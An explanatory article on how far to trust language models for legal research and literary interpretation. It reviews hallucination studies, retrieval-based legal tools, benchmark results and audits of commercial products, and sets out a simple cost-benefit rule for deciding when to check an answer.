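# How far to trust language models on legal and close-reading questions

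## What it means to trust an answer the right amount

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People now ask these chatbots what a statute requires, whether an insurance contract covers a loss, which court decisions support an argument and what a line of poetry means. The answers arrive in seconds, in clean prose, and usually express no doubt. Some are wrong, and the person asking often lacks the training to tell which.

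A person who gets an answer from a language model can err by acting on a false answer, or by discarding or laboriously redoing a true one. Researchers who study autopilots and factory controls developed a vocabulary for this problem long before chatbots existed. Most of it applies to language models, although they fail in different ways from those systems.

### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers first train the model to predict existing text (pretraining), then adjust it, often with human ratings, to follow instructions and give helpful replies. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) point out in *A practical risk framework for large language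 model use* that this procedure produces accurate and invented content with the same fluency.

Language models are more likely to get a fact wrong if it appears rarely in their training text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) distinguish patterns, such as grammar and spelling, from facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. A model can learn patterns from repetition, but it cannot work out a birthday from other birthdays. For a simplified setting, they proved that after pretraining, a model's rate of false answers will be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, at least about 20% of the model's birthday answers should be wrong. Models rarely miss country capitals, which appear many times. The proof assumes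 the training text has no errors, so cleaner data would not remove the problem, though later training does reduce it.

Legal and literary writing contain both sorts of material. The layout of a citation, the style of a judgment and the usual steps of a critical essay recur in a great many documents. The outcome of a minor county case, or the page on which a critic made a remark, may appear once or not at all. A model can therefore reproduce the form perfectly while getting the particulars wrong. In an earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave plausible titles, but none had the right title or year.

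Confident wording survives the later training partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Most of these were plain statements rather than emphatic ones, so they looked like correct answers. Assured legal prose is some evidence that a person has legal training, because it takes years to learn, but a model produces it whether or not the content is sound.

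A question can also lead a model into error if it contains a *false premise*, or mistaken assumption. For example, a tenant might ask which section of the housing act lets a landlord keep a deposit for late rent, when no section does. The most likely text to follow such a question is an answer that cites a section number. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, notes that researchers call the tendency to accept false premises in legal questions "contra-factual bias".

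### What retrieval changes

Many chatbots and most specialised legal tools now use *retrieval*. Before the model answers, the software searches the web or a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. This helps most with facts that are rare in the training text, since the model no longer has to reproduce them from learned patterns. It also gives the user sources to open and read.

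Language models that search for documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), still make errors. The search can return the wrong document, the model can misread the right one, or both faults can occur together. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) says this makes such systems harder to diagnose than a model on its own. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) found that weaker search tended to come with more invented content, so the two faults are not independent.

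Law is especially difficult for search software, which typically ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the question. Legal correctness depends on other things, such as whether a provision was in force on the relevant date, so a repealed section can match a question perfectly. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that retrieval has therefore replaced wholesale invention with a less obvious fault, in which models cite real documents incompletely or for the wrong period. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, gives examples from a sample of 25 unsupported statements. One answer presented a minority opinion as binding law, another changed a document's "shall not" to "may not", and others attached a correct statement to an unrelated document.

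*Groundedness* means that the source cited for a statement supports it, whether or not the statement is true. An accurate summary of a repealed statute is grounded but wrong about current law, while a correct rule cited to an irrelevant case is true but ungrounded. Studies also measure groundedness differently. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) counts a citation as grounded if the quoted passage appears anywhere in the source document, which is a lower bar than support. Even a supporting citation has limits as evidence, because models often attach a source to a claim they have already formed (*LabourCrew*, 2026). As Sharpton and colleagues point out, retrieval moves the checking problem but does not remove it.

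### Four kinds of question

How anyone could discover that an answer is wrong depends on the question. The examples below are invented, apart from the poem.

| Kind of question | Example | Is there an answer key? | Who could grade an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a source or rule | Which statute sets the time limit for appealing a small-claims judgment? | Yes, the current statute | Anyone able to find and read the current text |
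| Applying a stated rule to facts | The rule allows 30 days after service. Service took place on 3 March. Is a filing on 3 April in time? | Usually. Here the answer is no, by one day, unless a weekend or holiday rule extends the period | A lawyer, or a careful lay reader in a simple case |
| Deciding what disputed words mean | Does a policy that covers "vehicles" cover an electric scooter? | Not before a court decides, and then only where that ruling binds | Judges decide; lawyers can assess the arguments, and surveys can measure ordinary usage |
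| Interpreting a literary passage | Is the speaker of Robert Frost's "The Road Not Taken" proud of his choice or mocking himself? | No single key | Experienced readers of poetry, who may disagree |

Answer keys in law are less reliable than they appear in the table. Williams writes that the correct answer to a legal task is "rarely uncontested", because it can depend on the jurisdiction, the state of the doctrine and the lawyer's goal. Keys can also be wrong. Ahuja tested models on sorting financial clients into regulatory categories, and the answer key recorded one client's figures as meeting the legal thresholds when they fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third appeared to be perfect because its answer matched the error. Every automated safeguard missed the error, which was found only because a result looked implausible.

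A model asked to find sources can also leave out important ones. Williams distinguishes these errors of omission from errors of commission, which are present in the text, such as a made-up case or a misquotation. Suppose a model returns three genuine cases in support of a claim but misses the later decision that controls the point. A reader could look up all three, find them accurate and still lose the argument. Nothing in the answer shows that a decision is missing, so the reader would have to redo the research to find it.

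Answers to literary questions can be wrong, despite their reputation. In Frost's "The Road Not Taken", the speaker says that passing feet had worn the two roads "really about the same". Anyone with the poem in hand can see that this line is a problem for an interpretation that depends on one road being plainly less travelled. Most answers about disputed meaning, whether in a poem or a policy, combine material that a lay reader can check, such as quotations, with a judgement that takes an expert to assess.

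### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the standard definitions. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty, and reliance as behaviour, what the person then does with the system. The two can differ, as when someone distrusts a chatbot but uses its answer because they have no time to look anything up. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See illustrate too much trust with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and too little with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

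*Calibrated trust* in an answer means relying on it to the degree that answers of that kind are reliable. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong answers, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right ones or needlessly redoing them. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a good overall result does not establish good judgement. A person who accepts every answer from a tool that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, but will catch none of the errors.

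The reason for the trust matters as well. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust that comes from a lawyerly tone fails this test even when the answer happens to be correct, because the tone would have been the same had it been wrong. It appears to be common. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), which analysed 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems, found that most accounts mention no checking and that the advice persuaded people by its lawyer-like form and its reassurance. (Some of them may have checked without mentioning it.)

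"Calibration" can describe the model or its user. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% stated confidence are right. A user is well calibrated if they rely on the model only as much as its reliability warrants. One can be well calibrated when the other isn't, as when a user discounts the stated confidence of a model that always reports 99%, or ignores a well-calibrated model's low confidence in an answer.

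Published error rates help a user decide how far to trust a model, but an overall rate can hide poor performance on a particular task. One of the models that Ahuja tested was right on 92.7% of all items, but on only 31.9% of those that involved checking whether an account's closing balance followed from its transactions and by how much it was off. Those items were too small a part of the test to lower the average much, so a user who relied on the overall figure for a reconciliation would have been badly misled. Lee and See call the remedy functional specificity, which means trusting a system function by function instead of as a whole. Even an error rate for exactly the right kind of question can't show whether a particular answer is wrong. It gives a starting estimate of the risk, and what to do about that risk depends on the stakes.

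### When a check pays

Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error, *C* the cost of acting on it and *k* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *C*. With one, the user pays *k* for certain and still suffers the errors that slip through, for a total of *k* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *C*. The check is worth making when the second total is smaller, which reduces to:

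*p* × *d* × *C* > *k*

The rule assumes that an error takes no time or money to correct once found, and that the check never flags a correct answer as wrong. The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

Suppose a member of a reading group asks a chatbot about the Frost poem. There is a 30% chance that the answer is wrong, a 50% chance that half an hour of reading criticism would reveal the mistake, and a $4 cost for the mild embarrassment of repeating it. Checking the answer is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 × $4 = $0.60. If the half hour is worth $10 to the reader, they should skip the check.

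Someone else asks for the deadline to file a claim worth $20,000. Suppose the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and looking up the court's rule would take $30 worth of time and catch an error 95% of the time. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.95 × $20,000 = $950, far more than it costs. So the deadline answer is the one to check, even though it is one-sixth as likely to be wrong as the poem answer.

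Neither verdict requires a precise value of *p*, the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. Checking the deadline is worthwhile unless the chatbot is wrong less than about once in 630 such questions. For a reading group, checking the poem would not be worthwhile even if the answer were certain to be wrong. For a published essay, where the same mistake might cost $500, the check would be worth $75, well above its cost.

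The choice is often between a cheap check and a better one. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for this choice in chains of automated steps. The extra cost of the stronger check must be no more than the loss times the chance of error times the *extra* detection, with an allowance for new errors that the check cannot catch. For example, if asking a second chatbot about the deadline costs $1 and finds 40% of errors, going on to check the court's rule might add $29 and 55 percentage points of detection. With a 5% chance of error and a $20,000 loss, that extra detection is worth 0.05 × 0.55 × $20,000 = $550, so the court's rule is still worth checking.

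The kind of question mainly affects *d* and *k*. Looking up a quotation is quick and nearly conclusive. Rereading an answer almost never reveals a missing case, so *d* is close to zero however long the reader spends. For disputed meanings, checking can take nearly as much work as deciding the matter from scratch, and Ahuja concludes that a tool is not worth using there. Expertise also matters, because a reader who cannot recognise an error has a low *d*. Sharpton and colleagues advise researchers to spot-check low-stakes answers in their own field and to seek outside validation for anything beyond it, however reasonable it looks.

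Some people already reason roughly this way. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% of those who used chatbots described adjusting their trust to what was at stake. For lawyers, court penalties for false citations raise *C*, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers would not keep checking without these penalties. Lawyers also have professional duties that apply regardless of the calculation. According to Williams, the American Bar Association's guidance lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task, but a lawyer may not file a chatbot's work without any review.

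## Graded tests of legal questions

A graded test, or *benchmark*, is a set of questions whose answers experts have settled in advance. Researchers ask a model the questions and count how many it gets right, which gives a first estimate of how often it errs on questions of that kind. The estimate depends heavily on the form of the answer and what the graders accept as correct.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

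Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 1,042 questions from ten areas of Colombian law. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and three specialist evaluators reviewed them. Of these questions, 305 were multiple choice with four options each. Another 682 asked for a short answer, such as which article of a statute sets a requirement, and 55 described a situation and asked for a full legal analysis. The models could not search the web, so they answered from training alone.

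On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 86.9% and GPT-5.4 got 85.9%. The weakest model got 57.7%, and random guessing would get about 25%. The models did much worse on written answers. GPT-5.4 had the best average, 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model averaged below 0.309.

A score of 0.451 measures how closely a model's answers match an expert's, not the share of answers that were right. Two other language models marked each answer by comparing its claims with those in the expert's answer. A model loses marks for leaving out points the expert made and for adding points the expert didn't make, even true ones. Three-quarters of the score comes from a standard measure called F1, which here is twice the number of matching points divided by the total number of points in both answers. The remaining quarter measures similarity of meaning. If the expert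 makes four points, and a model gives three of them plus three accurate points of its own, its F1 is 6 divided by 10, or 0.6.

The human grades are easier to interpret. A legal expert, helped by two students who looked up each cited law, graded 323 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. The team judged 41.8% useful to a practising lawyer. The sample covers all 15 models, including weak ones, so the best models presumably did better. The study also has no human baseline, and Colombian lawyers working from memory might have scored poorly on many of these questions too.

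Writing a correct answer is harder than picking one from a list that already contains it. Models that did well at one task generally did well at the other, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). Multiple-choice scores are therefore a good way to compare models, but a poor guide to how often a model's written answers will be right, and people who consult a chatbot nearly always get written answers.

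Scores also varied widely around the averages. Of the 11,055 written answers, 39.2% scored below 0.3 and only 5.9% scored above 0.7. Manrique and colleagues separately measured how directly each answer addressed the question, and found almost no correlation with correctness (0.08 across all the answers). A reader can therefore infer almost nothing about whether an answer is correct from how directly it seems to address the question.

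Some of the lowest scores were on questions that look easy. The lowest-scoring question asked which magistrate wrote a 2025 ruling, and four of the ten lowest asked for article numbers in a 2022 statute on conciliation. Across all the models, the average score was 0.24 for naming the deciding judge and 0.28 for saying whether a rule exists, compared with 0.51 for explaining the difference between two legal concepts. This fits the earlier account of rare facts, since many documents discuss a given concept but very few name the judge who wrote a particular ruling. Names and article numbers are also the quickest things to look up.

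Asking a second chatbot is less of a safeguard than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that taking a majority vote does not help. That is a little too strong, because the vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, better than eleven of them individually. The other four beat it, though, so someone already using one of those would have lost accuracy by going with the majority.

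### Real laws cited for the wrong thing

The Colombian study also examined the laws that models cited to support their answers. On a subset of 350 questions, the models produced 5,140 citations with an identifying number, such as an article or statute number. GPT-5.4 graded 53.2% of these citations as correct, 45.2% as real laws that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as nonexistent.

Suppose a user checks only whether each citation is real. Out of 100 typical citations, about 47 are bad, and this check finds fewer than two of them. In the earlier calculation, *d*, the chance that a check finds an error, is therefore about 3%. Among the citations that pass, 54% are good, up from only 53% before the check. To find the other 45 or so bad citations, the user has to read the cited law and see whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

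The low rate of invention is probably due partly to how statutes are numbered. A code may have hundreds of consecutively numbered articles, so a wrong number usually belongs to a real article about something else. A wrong guess at a case name and page reference is much more likely to produce a case that never existed, so the proportions may not hold for case citations, where invented cases have embarrassed lawyers in court.

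GPT-5.4's citations were correct 90.3% of the time, against 23.1% for the weakest model, Nemotron 49B. Even at GPT-5.4's rate, an answer with ten citations would contain at least one incorrect citation about 64% of the time, if errors were independent.

The human team checked the cited laws in a sample of answers and agreed with the model grader 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. The humans agreed with the grader on every answer it flagged, so its mistakes in that sample were all bad citations it had missed. This suggests that the true error rate is somewhat higher than the grader reported. The figure for GPT-5.4 deserves more caution because the model was grading itself. Manrique and colleagues found that it was harsher on its own answers than on other models' when marking overall quality. That reduces the concern about favouritism, but a model that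 misremembers an article of law when answering might misremember it again when grading.

### Correct answers that still fail

A tenant can get the right answer from a chatbot and still be badly served, for instance if the answer relies on another state's law or should have begun by asking what kind of tenancy it was. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, built a test to catch such cases. They wrote 2,000 questions about renting a home in New South Wales, Australia, and kept 300 of them back for the final test. Two legal experts independently graded the responses on three separate matters:

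- **Legal correctness**: whether the response deals with the right issue, applies the right jurisdiction's rules and notices conditions or missing facts that could change the result.
- **Evidence**: whether a reader can find the cited material, whether it applies to this sort of tenancy and whether it supports the claim.
- **Safety of the decision to answer**: whether the system was right to answer at all, when it could have asked for a missing fact, declined or referred the person to someone who could help.

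A good mark on one could not make up for a bad mark on another. A response also failed outright if it contained any of seven serious faults:

- materially incorrect legal information
- law from the wrong jurisdiction or the wrong kind of tenancy
- a citation that is invented or that nobody can trace
- a deadline, amount, remedy, power or obligation stated without support
- a dangerous omission, or advice to do something unsafe
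- unsupported certainty about an important legal point
- an answer where the system should have asked, declined or referred

Liang and colleagues then ran the same model with progressively more safeguards. Each row of the table adds one to the row above.

| Set-up | Answer accuracy | Serious failures | Claims fully supported by cited evidence | Right decision on whether to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
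| Writes from the documents it retrieves | 82.3% | 20.7% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Filters out law that does not apply | 83.0% | 15.7% | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| Selects evidence before writing | 83.7% | 11.7% | 84.5% | 69.0% |
| Checks statements against the evidence | 83.7% | 8.0% | 91.2% | 69.0% |
| Can ask, decline or refer | 84.0% | 5.7% | 92.0% | 88.7% |

Accuracy barely moved, and the small rise could easily be chance, but serious failures fell from 62 out of 300 responses to 17. Someone choosing between these systems by accuracy alone would have seen almost no reason to prefer the last one.

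The simplest system gave 247 answers that matched the key, but only 176 of its responses met every requirement. So at least 71 of the correct answers, more than a quarter, had flaws that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed.

This result is partly due to the design. The researchers chose which faults to count and then built safeguards against them, so a drop in failures was to be expected. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the absolute rates reveal little about a leading chatbot in late 2026. The distinction between accuracy and serious failure matters more, because it is not specific to small models. A published accuracy figure for any legal tool doesn't show how the tool reached its correct answers, or whether it should have asked a question first.

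### Errors with the statute in front of the model

Pasting the relevant law into the chat is perhaps the simplest remedy for a model's faulty memory. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) tested this approach with 60 difficult articles from Vietnam's penal code, civil code and land law. Four models were each given every article and told to explain it in simple terms with a practical example. Each model did this twice per article, for 480 responses in all. Five trained law students then marked the errors, using a list of nine types.

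The responses contained 594 errors, or about 1.25 each on average. The largest group was 110 examples that were relevant to the article but reached the wrong legal conclusion. Another 98 errors were misinterpreted terms, 85 were omissions of an exception or limitation, and 80 were omissions of a core element of the rule.

An example in this test applies a rule to facts, which is what most people want when they ask about their own situation. A model can paraphrase an article correctly and then go wrong when it says what would happen to a particular landowner or heir. A reader with the text at hand can easily check the paraphrase line by line, but checking the conclusion takes more care because the article doesn't state it.

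Missing exceptions are less obvious to a reader because the explanation seems complete without them. But they are fairly easy to catch for someone who has the provision open and looks for words such as "unless" and "except". That is one reason to ask a chatbot to quote the provision in full, and then to read the original on an official site.

The students gave Claude 3 Opus the highest accuracy rating, 4.71 out of 5, but it also had the most errors, 196. The rating gave most weight to whether a response preserved the core of the rule and included its main conditions, and only a tenth to the example. A response could therefore score well and still mislead someone who relied on its example. The models date from 2024 and the graders were students, as Le acknowledges, so the error counts are a poor guide to how current systems perform. They do show that models can make a range of errors even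 when given the right text.

### Following the law more closely than judges do

In some tests the model does better than the professionals. The best known began as an experiment on people. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes and a realistic file on a fictitious car accident. The case touched more than one state, so the judges had to work out which state's law governed it (a *choice-of-law* problem). Their answer could limit the damages the injured person received.

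Klerman and Spamann gave judges different versions of the case, varying whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, where the accident happened and where both parties lived (Kansas or Nebraska), and which side attracted sympathy. One court had to apply a fixed rule, while the other applied an open-ended standard, which asks which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and so leaves more to the judge. The experiment produced at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, and none that sympathy did. In an early version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann remarked that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

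Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago later gave the same problem to GPT-5. The model followed the law in 100% of its decisions, compared with 52% for the judges. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the judges had been inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

The task suits language models. The file contained the facts, so there was no witness to assess and no client to question. The doctrine is standard material that law schools teach and courts have explained many times, and models learn such material well. A score of 100% on variations of one problem also doesn't show that a model would do as well on legal questions generally. The Colombian test covers hundreds of separate points of law, so it better indicates the breadth of a model's knowledge.

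The meaning of the 52% is also disputed. Posner and Saran followed the original experiment in counting any departure from the law as an error, but they noted that a judge applying an open-ended standard may be properly using the discretion it allows. This argument is weaker for the judges who had to apply the fixed rule. They followed the law somewhat more often, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. If discretion explained most of the departures, there should be a clear gap between the two groups, though with only 61 judges spread over eight versions of the case, the experiment could easily have missed it. The 48% is probably a mixture of mistakes and deliberate departures, in unknown proportions.

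Posner himself doubts that the model's consistency makes it a better judge. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done, while the judges responded to sympathy. Posner and Saran inferred that the model must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals too. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes this inference with some delight. It assumes that professionals are right wherever they differ from students. Someone who thinks sympathy has no place in a war-crimes appeal could draw the opposite conclusion from the same data.

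In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) examined this rigidity on a much larger scale. They ran six experiments using short invented cases and collected about 50,000 decisions from three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. People tended to weigh the rule against the fairness of the result. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference.

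This affects how to phrase a question. "What does the law say about my landlord keeping the deposit?" and "Is it fair for my landlord to keep the deposit?" may each get an answer that leaves out half of what a court would consider. Someone deciding whether to sue needs the answer to a third question, what a judge is likely to do. A model that states the doctrine perfectly could still predict rulings badly where judges follow the doctrine only about half the time. Katz and Zamir found that models became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but remained far more rigid than people.

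The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Getting the same answer to a repeated question is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is right, because a model that misinterprets the law can make the same mistake each time.

### What a score leaves out

All these tests grade against an agreed answer, so they leave out many of the questions people take to lawyers, which often have no agreed answer. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by comparing models with people. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, 16 US law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons between answers to students' questions about contract law, and preferred the AI's answer to another professor's 75% of the time. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* reports that they flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers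 as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of the professors' answers.

These results are impressive, but the written scores in Colombia were low. Several differences between the tests could explain the contrast. First-year contract law is among the most thoroughly documented subjects in American legal education, while some of the Colombian questions turned on a single recent ruling. The professors compared explanations with each other, not with an answer key. Models should also be best at giving clear, well-organised explanations of established principles. The Stanford study supports relying on a chatbot to explain what "consideration" means in contract law, but gives much less support for relying on one to say whether a particular contract is enforceable.

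Comparing models with people can also reveal faults that an answer key would miss. Many areas of law depend on what a "reasonable person" would do, and no answer key exists for that. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a study in which Christopher Buccafusco and two computer scientists, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel, compared chatbots' judgements of reasonableness with those of humans. The chatbots performed well in some areas but showed trends that worried the researchers.

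Test questions are also tidier than real ones. Liang and colleagues note that theirs are simpler than many renters' own accounts of their problems. Someone writing to a chatbot about an eviction may not mention the decisive date until the fourth paragraph, or may leave it out because it didn't seem important. A benchmark question normally includes the facts that matter and few that don't, so the model doesn't have to pick them out or ask for them, which is much of a lawyer's work. Accuracy on such questions is probably closer to an upper limit than to what a user with a complicated situation should expect.

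Changes in the law can make both a model's knowledge and a test's answer key out of date. Several of the hardest Colombian questions concerned rulings from 2023 to 2025, some too recent to have been in the models' training data. A chatbot that can search the web might find those rulings, so the scores may understate how well it would do. Liang and colleagues fixed their collection of tenancy law at a particular date. If parliament later amends a notice period, a model that correctly gives the new one will lose a mark. A high score on an older test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles provisions that have changed since.

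A model may also have been trained on the test questions, since a benchmark that has been online for a year may be part of its training text, answers included. Liang and colleagues grouped questions about the same legal issue, so that none of the questions they used to develop the system was closely related to a test question. That guards against tuning the system to its own test, but doesn't affect what was already in the underlying model's training text. The Colombian researchers had a better defence because they collected many of their questions at workshops between November 2025 and March 2026, too late for most of the models to have trained on them.

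The judges' experiment is more likely to have appeared in the model's training data. A working paper describing it had been public since January 2021, so GPT-5 may have learned about the problem, including what its designers thought the law required, before Posner and Saran asked it to decide the case. This would not explain its whole performance, because the doctrine is well known and a capable model could apply it without help. But it makes the perfect score weaker evidence of how the model would handle a dispute that nobody has written about.

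## Audits of legal research products and public chatbots

Benchmarks mostly test a language model by itself, but people use products in which a company has combined a model with a search system, a document collection and its own hidden instructions. An audit puts questions to the finished product, so it measures what customers get, though it often can't show which component caused an error.

### The Stanford and Yale audit of 2024

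US lawyers do most of their research on Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, or its rival LexisNexis. In late 2023 and early 2024, both companies added chatbots that search their databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations to nearly zero. Neither company published evidence for these claims. The best figures then available, from Matthew Dahl and colleagues (2024), showed that general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries, but did not cover products that search legal databases.

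Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, took that study as their starting point and tested the companies' claims between March and May 2024. They assembled 202 questions and preregistered them, which means that they filed the questions publicly before running the test. They therefore could not quietly drop questions that the products handled well. The set had four parts:

- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation
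- 70 questions that depend on place or date, such as whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard
- 30 questions of plain fact, such as who wrote a given opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels

People with legal training graded every response by hand. They marked a response incorrect if it contained any false information. If it was correct, they checked its citations and marked it *misgrounded* if a cited source did not support the claim or did not apply, for instance because a later court had overruled it, and *ungrounded* if key claims had no citation. Magesh and colleagues counted incorrect and misgrounded responses as hallucinations, refusals and ungrounded responses as incomplete, and correct, properly cited responses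 as accurate.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, derived from the others, matters most to someone who already has an answer on the screen. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, so a larger share of them contained hallucinations. It searched only a library of practice guides and often found nothing relevant.

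Magesh and colleagues also put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents. It hallucinated more often overall than the legal products. But when the two Thomson Reuters products answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

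### A real case that had abolished the rule

One error concerned police searches of cars in California. Lexis+ AI answered that if a driver can't produce identification, officers may make a limited search of places where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It based this rule on a decision known as *Arturo D.* and also cited *People v. Lopez*.

The answer cited *Lopez* in support of a rule that *Lopez* had ended. *Lopez* is a real decision on the right subject, and it discusses *Arturo D.*, but it overrules that case. Looking up the case name or skimming the opinion for the relevant words would not reveal the error. To find it, a user has to read far enough to learn what the court decided.

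Many of the other errors were of this kind. In several cases, Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the court had held, and it once credited a court with a position that the opinion had attributed to the defendant. Such mistakes suggest that the tool found a relevant case but misread it. Magesh and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, against 28% for Lexis+ AI, where poor retrieval was the most common cause. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis users more than Westlaw users.

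The Westlaw tool also made some uncited statements that came from overruled cases. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software wrote the sentence first and then suppressed any citation that Westlaw's warning system had flagged as bad law. If so, readers saw the statement without the citation that could have revealed the problem. An uncited sentence in an otherwise heavily cited answer is a good place to start checking.

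False premises caused fewer errors than expected. Accuracy was highest on questions that contained them, and a tendency to agree with the user contributed to no more than 6% of any legal product's hallucinations. The finding is tentative because there were only 22 such questions. The graders were also lenient on these questions, accepting a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the search had found no relevant sources.

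### What the vendors answered, and how the figures have aged

Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to its main Westlaw tool three times, and granted it only after they released their first results. It responded to the 33% figure by disclosing an internal error rate of 10%. Guha, Zhang and colleagues point out in *There is no free benchmark* (2026) that different questions might explain the gap, but that nobody outside the company can tell because it did not reveal how it built its test. LexisNexis said that it did not promise perfection, only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. The *Lopez* answer meets that definition because its link leads to a real case.

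A fairer objection is that the questions were harder than ordinary ones. Magesh and colleagues agree that they chose difficult material, and say they never meant to estimate how often lawyers encounter errors in daily work. They wanted to learn whether retrieval had solved the problem, and a hard test is reasonable for that purpose. The 33% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a typical Westlaw answer was wrong, even in 2024.

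The grading was also imperfect. A fourth evaluator regraded 48 responses without seeing the original grades and agreed with them 85% of the time. With about 200 questions per product, sampling error alone adds five or six percentage points of uncertainty either way. The gap between Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool is too large for these errors to explain, but smaller differences are not.

The audit is now mainly of historical interest. LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon after the test, and the Westlaw tool appears to have run on GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The law has also changed. Ask Practical Law AI had answered that a person under a domestic-violence restraining order could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Graders correctly marked this as a hallucination, since the appeals court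 there had struck down the federal ban. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, so the same answer would then have been correct.

### Products that outscored lawyers

*VLAIR*, an October 2025 study of legal research, gives a much more favourable picture. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, compared three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with human lawyers. Large US law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, along with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

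The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. The specialist products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and the lawyers scored lower than all of them. On sources, the specialist products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT. ChatGPT's sources were better only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it searched the open web while the others often kept to their own databases.

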